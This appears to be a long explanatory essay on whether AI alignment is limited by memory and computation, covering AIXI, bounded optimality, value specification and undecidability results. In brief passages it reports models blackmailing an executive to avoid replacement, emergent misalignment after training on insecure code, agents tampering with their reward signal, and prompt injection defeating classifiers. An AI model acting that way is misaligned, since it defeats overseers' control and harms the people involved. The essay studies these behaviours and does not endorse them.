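2. Suppose the safe networks had positive volume. A theorem by the mathematician Henri Lebesgue then guarantees a safe network w such that safe networks fill almost all of any sufficiently small ball around it.
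3. M varies continuously with the parameters and, in general, has a slope at w. A step downhill therefore reduces the margin.
4. So unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close to w, which contradicts the second step.

The fourth step does not follow. If the margin of w is greater than ε, then by continuity it stays greater than ε under any small enough change to w, so a ball of safe networks surrounds w. Yao's assumption therefore implies the opposite of his theorem, because the safe networks have positive volume if even one network has a margin above ε. His reasoning at most suggests that networks with a margin of exactly ε form a thin set.

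The memory needed to specify human values depends on how exactly they must be specified. Suppose a robot has a single parameter, the temperature at which it stops, and the designer can set it anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees. If the owner accepts any threshold between 45 and 55, a tenth of the settings are safe. If she insists on exactly 50, the safe setting has measure zero. An arbitrary exact number has infinitely many digits, so storing it would take infinite memory. Real networks use a fixed number of bits for each parameter, often 16, so they have a finite number of settings.

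Yao claims that the result also holds for every positive error tolerance, but it fails at a tolerance of 100%, which every network meets. His proof treats the networks that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. His experiment is also evidence against the theorem. In a random sample of 50,000 simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If safe policies had measure zero, the sample should have contained none.

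Besides, a target with zero volume can still be reached. A marble rolls towards the lowest point of a bowl, even though that point has no area. Training similarly adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error, so trained models are not random draws. Yao also has a theorem that training paths almost surely miss the safe set, but one of its axioms is that a typical path starting outside the set never enters it, which is nearly the whole conclusion. A more defensible claim would be that training finds safe behaviour only when somebody supplies an error measure that leads there.

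A safe behaviour can also be rare and still take little memory to specify. Yao calculates that with ten inputs, if exactly one behaviour counts as safe, it is one of the 2^1,024 possible tables for the ten-sensor robot. Anyone who knows which behaviour it is can write it down in 128 bytes. In Yao's example, the safe behaviour is to output zero every time, which takes only a few words to describe. These objections don't affect his separate result about how hard checking is, which is the one Großmann cites.

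### Defining values by reference

The short phrase "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" specifies an exact number that would take about 10^30 bits to write down. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses this example to explain how a text could specify human values without listing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

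Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the best-known version. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The online forum LessWrong distinguishes this plan for building an AI from the moral theory that "right" means whatever such a process would yield. An engineer could adopt the plan without believing the theory.

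Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea exact. His definition starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a description of a simulated environment in which that person can reflect for centuries with powerful resources. The person's final decision becomes the AI's utility function, which scores possible outcomes. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a similar definition in one line: the utility of a world is how good the page's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

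Such a text would take much less computation to write down than to evaluate. Most of Christiano's text would be the brain model, which would take up a few hundred terabytes by the synapse estimate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain's electrical activity in detail would take about 10^22 operations a second, so five centuries of reflection would take 1.6 × 10^32 operations. That is hundreds of thousands of times more than the largest AI training runs of 2025, but far below Lloyd's limit of 10^120 for the universe. If the simulated person may also run any computer program for any length of time, the computation has no upper limit, though the text is hardly any longer.

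Yudkowsky recognises that this affects his own thesis. He considers a 100-state Turing machine that finds human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produces a species like ours. Its rule table would fit into about 220 bytes. If such a machine exists, human values do have a short description, but using it would take an impractical amount of computation and would mean creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. He therefore limits his thesis to methods that need a realistic and acceptable amount of computation. Under that limit, how hard values are to specify no longer depends on description length alone.

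An AI might need only an approximate result. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below 2^(2^100) to about one part in 10^30 without counting them, because the prime number theorem describes how primes become less common among larger numbers. Nobody has a comparable theorem about human reflection, so an AI would have to estimate the outcome from what it knows about people.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that the engineers would settle moral questions without noticing. For instance, they would have to decide whether the simulated person ever gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but experiencing it may be part of why they sympathise with others. The engineers would also have to choose whose brain to use and when to stop the simulation, and each choice could change the result. This is a serious problem for Christiano's proposal, but more memory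 would not solve it, because each choice adds only a little to the text and the difficulty is knowing which choice is right.

Referring to a person's values doesn't always require simulating the person. The shopping assistant in Christiano's account of intent alignment has a living employer, and can resolve a doubtful case by asking him, as long as he knows what he wants.

### Behaviour leaves values open

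Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine could not work out people's values from observation alone, even if it watched them forever and remembered everything. They assume that the machine already knows a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state of her world. Further observation would add nothing, since the machine already predicts all her behaviour perfectly.

To explain the policy π, the machine has to split it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The pair fits the policy if p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that fits. To prove it, choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward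 function is.

Every evening a woman sets her alarm for six, and every morning she switches it off and stays in bed. She may want to get up early but lack the willpower. She may want to do exactly what she does. Or she may dislike everything she does and always choose the option she likes least. All three accounts predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists usually do with rival explanations, favours the wrong ones here. The machine can describe her as perfectly rational, or as perfectly anti-rational, using only her policy and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account must also describe her biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

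Any realistic account also has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The two differ by a single bit, which no amount of behavioural data can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does without knowing which account is right, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

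Their claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by psychological evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behaviour. Their proofs about simplicity also assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, though most languages meet that condition. A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only outward behaviour. Brain scans might narrow the options, but somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting.

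People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot justify these assumptions. One of them might be that people mostly mean what they say when they calmly describe their wishes. A complete description of the woman's policy would include what she says about mornings, but a machine would still need a reason to believe her. Infinite memory would not remove the need for such assumptions, but they fit into human brains, so they are finite and designers can build them in.

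### What language models know about human values

Language models learn from text in which people constantly apply these assumptions, such as when they write about what they regret, what they were trying to do, or which of their friends is being unreasonable. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He took this as evidence against the older view that specifying values would be one of the hardest parts of alignment. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

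Barnett's observation is compatible with the thesis that values are complex, because that thesis concerns an AI that cannot learn from humans, and language models are trained on trillions of words written by humans. The observation also suggests another upper bound on the memory needed to specify human values. A model with 405 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 810 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary external hard drive holds. If the model represents human values adequately, 810 gigabytes is enough to store them, along with everything else it has learned.

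It is harder to say whether a language model's grasp of human values is adequate. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from the New York Times column The Ethicist, and the raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This shows that people liked the advice, but not that it was right. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had warned against trusting an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers without any apparent source, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. A language model's answers do have a source, but developers train these models partly on human approval, so the warning still applies to some extent.

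Knowing what people value in general may also not be enough to decide a particular case. Großmann reports a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Classifiers for detecting these instructions did little better than chance when the attacker manipulated the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. The classifiers seem to lack information about the circumstances here, rather than about human values.

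The evidence that models fail to act on information they have is stronger. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers managed a fictional company's email and found that an executive planned to replace them. Many blackmailed him, and some did so after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical, which means they had the relevant fact about human values and acted against it.

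Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which the original model never did. In the version of the paper that Nature published in January 2026, the share was as high as 50% in some cases. The effect did not appear when the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reversed this kind of change in a model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

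## Does an aligned agent have to compute the best possible action?

A machine with an adequate account of human values still has to decide what to do. Economists usually describe ideal choice as expected-utility maximisation. The agent gives every possible outcome a score U, multiplies each score by the probability that an action a leads to that outcome, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

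EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome).

An agent making a single choice among ten actions has to compute only ten totals, one for each action. If it plans ahead, the number grows exponentially with the number of steps, because b options at each of h steps give b^h plans. A robot that picks one of ten movements every second has 10^60 plans for the next minute. For the next two minutes it has 10^120, which is Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the observable universe can have performed so far.

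A good plan must also respond to events. The household robot with ten sensors has two actions and 1,024 possible readings, so each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 2,048. After 37 steps there are about 3.3 × 10^122 possible histories.

Finding the exact best action doesn't always require checking every possibility. If the current reading contains everything that matters, two histories that end in the same reading call for the same action. The robot can start from the last step and work backwards, finding the best action for each of the 1,024 readings. This takes about two million small calculations per step, or 78 million for all 37, which a laptop can do in about a second. The shortcut fails if there are too many situations to list, or if hidden facts matter, such as whether a child crawled behind the sofa ten minutes ago. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter,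 2015) cites proofs that planning with hidden facts and no end date is undecidable in general.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes how the agent receives observations and numerical rewards, and assumes only that some program generates them in response to its actions. At each step, AIXI does the following.

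1. It considers every program that could be the world and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n. A program of ten bits therefore counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits.
2. It discards the programs that would not have produced its observations so far.
3. It uses the remaining programs, with their weights, to predict the total reward from every possible strategy.
4. It takes the first action of the best strategy, observes the result, and starts again.

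Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one could. A world could then run that program to predict AIXI's next action. It would give no reward as long as AIXI acted as predicted, and full reward at every step after AIXI first did anything else. This world is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w from the start. As rewards of zero keep arriving, the reward AIXI expects from acting as predicted falls towards zero and eventually drops below w. Deviating is still worth at least w, on a scale where full reward forever counts as 1, because this world fits every observation so far. AIXI must therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

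The proof covers Turing machines, so if alignment required AIXI's standard of choice, even unbounded memory would not be enough to achieve it.

An approximately best action is easier to compute than the best one. Leike and Hutter call a function limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it comes as close as you like to the right one, even though nobody can tell when it is close. AIXI in its original form is not even limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and no program can reliably confirm an exact tie. The original formula also omits every future that ends, so the agent can prefer a tiny reward in a world that continues to a large one in a world that then stops. Leike and Hutter make the agent limit computable by accepting any action within ε of the best and by counting rewards in futures that end.

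For some choices of the programming language that sets AIXI's weights on possible worlds, no algorithm can stay within 1/9 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the agent already knows the rules of its world, that world never stops, and later rewards count for less, then some algorithm can come within any positive ε of the best value. Suppose each reward counts 1% less than the one before, and ε is 0.01. Rewards after the first 528 steps contribute less than 0.005 in total, so the agent can ignore them. Much of AIXI's demand for computation therefore comes from requiring one agent to handle every computable world.

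Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Its user sets a maximum length l and a maximum running time t for the programs it considers. Before it takes any actions, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward from the actions they select. At each step, it runs all of these programs and takes the action selected by the one with the highest reward estimate.

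AIXItl needs on the order of t · 2^l operations per step, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of operations per program. With programs of up to 100 bits and 1,000 operations each, a single action takes about 10^33 operations, over a million times more than the largest AI training runs of 2025. With 400 bits, it exceeds Lloyd's limit for the universe. The search for proofs usually takes even more computation, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. However, AIXItl's own code is short and hardly grows as l and t increase.

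AIXItl is also guaranteed to do at least as well as another program only if that program is within AIXItl's limits and can back up its advice with a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that gives excellent advice but can't prove that the advice is good, which most human experts couldn't do either.

### What unlimited computation leaves unsolved

AIXI is useless as a practical design, but it is an example of a method that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares promoted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The method is to work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real machine. The article *unbounded analysis* illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed that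 he understood what Poe had not, the work a chess program has to do, by describing a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could run that program, and it took another 47 years for Deep Blue to beat the world champion.

For alignment, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, so none of the difficulty comes from the complexity of human values. Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how to write even this program.

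A method like AIXI's would work if the goal were a high score from an indestructible box. The computer could use each candidate program to predict the score, without looking inside the program, and choose the actions with the highest predicted score. If the computer can open the box, however, its best plan is probably to do so and set the score to the maximum. Putting a diamond detector in the box doesn't help, because the computer would then tamper with the detector. *unbounded analysis* credits AIXI with the first exact description of this kind of misalignment. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI pursues its reward signal rather than what the signal was supposed to measure.

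To pursue diamond itself, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and keep track of them when the model changed, for instance after the computer discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The article *diamond maximizer* calls this problem ontology identification, and argues that it would remain even for a computer that existed outside the physical world and could never damage itself.

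Large language models have since made part of this look easier. A model trained on text and images has a usable concept of diamond, and researchers can partly locate such concepts inside a network. But if a designer rewards a system whenever that concept is active, the reward is another score, which the system might raise by activating the concept when no diamond is present.

Imagining unlimited computation can also make a problem look harder or easier than it is. It can look harder because an exhaustive search finds every way of breaking into the box, including many that no realistic system would discover. It can look easier when the extra computation removes the difficulty. *Unbounded analysis* considers an agent that has to design a trustworthy successor. With unlimited computation, the agent could simulate the successor exactly, but then it would have to be larger than the successor,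 and the real problem is how to trust a system more capable than yourself. The diamond example still shows that more computation does not supply a goal.

### Choosing well enough

Ordinary life suggests that an aligned agent doesn't need to find the best possible action. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He proposed that they satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset standard and then take it. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price.

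An agent that satisfices, accepting any plan that is good enough, can avoid searching through every possible plan. Suppose one plan in a hundred is good enough, and the agent examines plans at random. It will need to examine 100 on average to find an acceptable one, and it has a 99% chance of finding one within 459, whether there are a thousand plans in total or 10^120. The amount of searching depends on how rare acceptable plans are. If only one in 10^30 is good enough, random search is infeasible, and the agent needs some knowledge of where to look.

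A satisficer also has to recognise an acceptable plan. A robot that accepts any plan leading to a clean floor might throw out everything that was lying on it. So satisficing reduces the computation but still relies on the right standard. (Quantilizers, a later design, limit optimisation on purpose by choosing at random among good options.)

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a more exact standard for limited machines. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time. They argue that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A program that searches a chess game to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first. They therefore look for the best program rather than the best action:

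l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on machine M.

Russell and Subramanian judge a program by its average score on a given machine across a set of environments, including any penalty for being late. A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program has the highest average score, and Russell and Subramanian call such a program bounded-optimal.

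In the paper's worked example, a machine has three decision rules. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. A deadline arrives at a random moment within the next 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best decision it has reached.

| Program | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| First rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Second rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
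| Third rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| First rule, then second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No other order has a value above 0.25, so a machine that always used its best rule would do worse than one that used its second best. If the deadline always came after exactly 10 seconds, the third rule alone would be the best program, with a value of 0.7.

This standard is always achievable, but finding the best program can be very difficult. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know the best program for chess on an ordinary computer. The best program for a weak machine may also perform too poorly to trust. The designer supplies the score, and a program that is bounded-optimal for the wrong score is misaligned even though it makes the best use of its hardware.

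More computation can make the outcome worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When two players with unlimited memory and computation know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, each expects betrayal in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that nearly full cooperation becomes stable if the players' memories are small enough. In the simplest case, a player with fewer than 100 internal states can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to betray.

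### Failures of competence and failures of aim

A chess program that searches for winning moves but misses a trap isn't competent enough. If a program detects the trap and plays into it because someone reversed the sign of its score, the problem is its goal. More computation helps the first program play better, but it makes the second lose faster.

A 2002 experiment described by Soares shows a failure of aim in a simple system. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One of the resulting circuits contained no working oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. This circuit fully met the search's scoring criterion, and a more powerful search would probably have found more tricks of this kind.

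When an agent has to decide how long to think, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from its objective or from too little computation. Suppose a household robot is about to mix two cleaning products. A quick rule takes one second and gives a decision worth 0.90, while a slower rule, which checks for poisonous gas, takes ten seconds and gives one worth 0.99. If the robot's objective subtracts c for each second, the slower rule is better only when c is below 0.01. If a designer who is impatient with slow robots sets c at 0.02, the robot will skip the check. If it then fills the kitchen with poisonous gas, the cause is the value of c in its objective, even though it will look as though the robot lacked the computation to foresee the harm.

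Now suppose the designer penalized delay correctly. The robot knows what both bottles contain, but it has to act before it can work out how the contents react. This is a failure of competence, and by Christiano's definition the robot is still aligned with its owner. One might object that a robot with the right aim would have taken its own limits into account and asked first. If it didn't, it either misjudged how much it had overlooked or cared too little about unexamined risks, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

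A lack of computation can also change what a system pursues. A chess program that can't search to the end of the game needs a substitute for winning, such as the number of pieces it has left, which was one of Shannon's suggestions. Such a program will sometimes capture a pawn even though doing so loses the game. Similarly, a machine that can't trace how its actions affect people might rely on the number of complaints it receives, and end up preventing complaints rather than harm. This is the best argument that alignment depends on computation. But the system needs only enough computation to keep the substitute's errors tolerable. That may be a lot, but it is far less than finding the best possible action would take. An agent can often manage with less if it can stop and ask, though this isn't safe for a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway.

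### An agent inside its world

AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. A real machine is part of its world, which can damage or rewrite it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI named this situation embedded agency in 2018. An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete model of its world, and it may have to reason about other agents as complex as itself.

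AIXI's theory doesn't cover such cases. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. AIXI also cannot represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it from thinking.

The most direct fix is to let the agent treat its own actions as data that follow the same laws as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. They call the modified agent joint AIXI and consider a simple world in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. This is partly because some candidate programs stop producing output,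 so the agent's probabilities add up to less than one. Once Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to one, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic world that continues forever, whatever actions it takes.

The failure is proved only for actions picked by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They prefer an earlier design, reflective AIXI, which relies on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. This allows an agent to reason about others of its own kind. Reflective AIXI is limit computable, but its computation is still unbounded, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as its main weakness. They conclude that a theory of embedded agents remains incomplete. This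 gap matters to anyone who wants a proof that a powerful machine will behave well, but it does not show that an embedded agent needs infinite memory to behave well.

### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

A limited agent also doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Someone who has learned the rules of arithmetic still has to work out whether a given 200-digit number is prime. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start.

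In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and any algorithm that meets this condition counts as a logical inductor.

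The condition guarantees that the price of each statement eventually settles down. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60 for unlimited profit, which the condition forbids. The final prices are also coherent, so a statement never has a higher probability than a statement it implies. For some families of statements, the prices become accurate long before proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also shows that a logical inductor gradually approaches a distribution at least as broad as the one AIXI uses for prediction, although no algorithm can compute AIXI's distribution exactly.

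These guarantees set no date by which a logical inductor's prices must be accurate. Someone could replace its prices for the first billion days with nonsense and it would still count as a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a limited time. A machine that used one to judge whether a plan will hurt somebody might be completely wrong on the day it has to act. The original algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

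Logical induction shows that a machine can reason consistently about its own unfinished calculations without infinite computation, since the algorithm does only a finite amount of work each day. A safety case also needs a limit on the error after a stated amount of work, like the one the robot's technician got from random testing.

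## Do undecidability theorems show that alignment cannot be checked?

People will want to know that a system won't do harm before they give it real power. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can determine this correctly for every possible program, and several authors conclude that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI is aligned. The theorem is correct, but its implications for alignment depend on whether anyone needs a method that works for every possible program.

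### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell them apart in every case.

Suppose somebody claims to have a program H that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always correctly replies "stops" or "runs forever" after a finite time. A program's text is a string of characters, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. We can therefore use H to write a program D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following.

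1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text.
2. If the reply is "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the reply is "runs forever", D stops.

When D receives its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist, however much memory or time it is allowed.

The difficulty also affects programs that don't use their own text. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Nobody knows whether this program ever stops, because the conjecture, which dates from 1742, has been neither proved nor disproved.

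### From halting to harm

A program counts as safe here if it never does harm on any input. Suppose someone claims to have a harm checker, which reads any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program Q that ignores its own input and does two things.

1. Q runs P on x in a sealed simulation that cannot affect anything outside.
2. If that run ends, Q does something harmful, such as opening the valves of a chemical plant.

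Suppose a program Q does harm if program P stops on input x, and is otherwise safe. A harm checker that worked on every program could then be used to find out whether P stops on x. Since we can write such a Q for any P and x, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, suppose a household robot with unlimited memory first searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and knocks over a bookcase if it finds one. Nobody currently knows whether this robot is safe, because the conjecture has been neither proved nor disproved.

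In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. His proof uses a program Q that first runs a program P and then, if P stops, imitates a third program. If P never stops, Q behaves like a program that loops forever on every input. If the looping program has the property, as it does when the property is "never does harm", the third program is chosen to lack it. If the looping program lacks the property, the third program is chosen to have it. An algorithm that could tell whether Q has the property could therefore also tell whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

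Rice's theorem covers what programs do, not how their text looks, so an algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. For questions about what programs do, the theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct, definite answer for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an early application of the halting problem to machine ethics, notes that an algorithm may still give correct answers for some inputs. A checker can even avoid all errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

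Harm is also easier to confirm than safety. A tester can run a program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. This procedure will eventually reveal any harm, but it can never confirm that a program is safe, because it would have to run forever.

### A superintelligence that can run any program

The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a control program that lets a superintelligence act only after a function called Harm confirms that it will not hurt anyone. Their proof that no algorithm can compute Harm is essentially the one above, in which a program first runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms people. To connect the proof with AI, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its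 input, the state of the world, is arbitrarily complex. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy, who is himself pessimistic about controlling AI, remarks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They give the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, which is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also responds to the assumption about superintelligence, saying that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but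 people choose what to calculate for a reason.

A system that runs arbitrary programs, such as an operating system, can still have provable safety properties. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and later proofs showed that it stops programs from altering memory they have no permission to change. These proofs hold for every program because they concern how seL4 responds to requests, not what the program computes. Harm to people is harder to contain than changes to memory, because a program that can only send text might still persuade its reader to do something terrible.

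Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This may be true, but it is a judgement about which systems would be useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. They also accept that approximate methods could contain a superintelligence with any error rate above zero, however small, so their argument rules out only error-free containment.

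The paper uses the busy beaver problem, the search for the Turing machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols before it stops, to show how hard such questions are in practice. In 2021 mathematicians had solved it only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine they knew of stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might have run for longer and then stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and proved that the known machine was the winner. People were therefore able to settle every five-state machine despite undecidability, but it took them decades. One six-state machine, Antihydra, stops only if a certain number sequence behaves in an unexpected way, and nobody knows how to prove that it doesn't, even though the machine is far smaller than any useful AI.

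Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey several dozen results of this kind and sort them by cause into limits of deduction, limits of induction, indistinguishable explanations, trade-offs and intractability. They treat the claims that AI is uncontainable and unverifiable as consequences of Rice's theorem, and conclude that 100% guarantees are impossible but probabilistic ones are attainable. They add that certainty is also impossible because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This is the more serious problem for an engineer because it affects even simple programs. For example, a proof that a robot stops whenever its sensor detects a person does not guarantee that the robot will stop for a person if the sensor is broken.

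### Safe programs without a proof of safety

An engineer who wants certainty about one system needs only a proof about that system, not an algorithm that works for all systems. But proofs have limits too, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. If a formal system F is consistent, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted in F. F also cannot prove its own consistency.

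This leads to a safe program that F cannot prove safe. The program checks every possible proof in F, one by one, and opens the valves of the chemical plant if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, no such proof exists and the valves stay shut. But proving in F that the program is safe would amount to proving in F that F is consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible. A stronger system could prove this program safe, but there would be another safe program whose safety that system could not prove.

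The valve program never does harm, even though F can't prove it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue from results by Turing and Gödel that full alignment is impossible, but their inference that misalignment is inevitable therefore doesn't follow. The statement from King's College London that alignment cannot be both perfect and guaranteed is closer to what the theorems support, if "guaranteed" means guaranteed by a method that works for every system. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a useful AI would be among the unprovable cases. A more likely obstacle is that a proof exists but is far too long for anyone to find.

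In 2025 Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan used a similar argument to show that an AI cannot be safe, trusted and as capable as people in every respect. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. In a simplified version of their proof, a program G asks the AI whether G will stop. If the AI says that G stops, G loops forever. If it gives any other reply, including "don't know", G stops. A safe AI therefore has to reply "don't know", and G stops. A person who trusts the AI can work out that G stops and say so, but if the AI said so, G would loop forever.

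The proof is valid for these definitions, but the person's advantage comes from the choice of question. Someone could just as easily write a program that asks a person, Alice, whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she says. Alice couldn't answer correctly, but an AI watching her could. The AI in the proof also stays safe in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense and only fails to answer a trick question. They note that real deployments could rely on less strict definitions.

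### Every real machine has finite memory

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited tape. A real machine has some fixed number of bits n, counting everything that can change as it runs, so it has at most 2^n configurations. Suppose for now that it receives no input after it starts. Each configuration then determines the next, so within 2^n steps the machine must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat the same cycle from then on. We can therefore find out whether it will ever do harm by running a copy for 2^n steps, since any harmful action it will ever take must occur at least once in that time.

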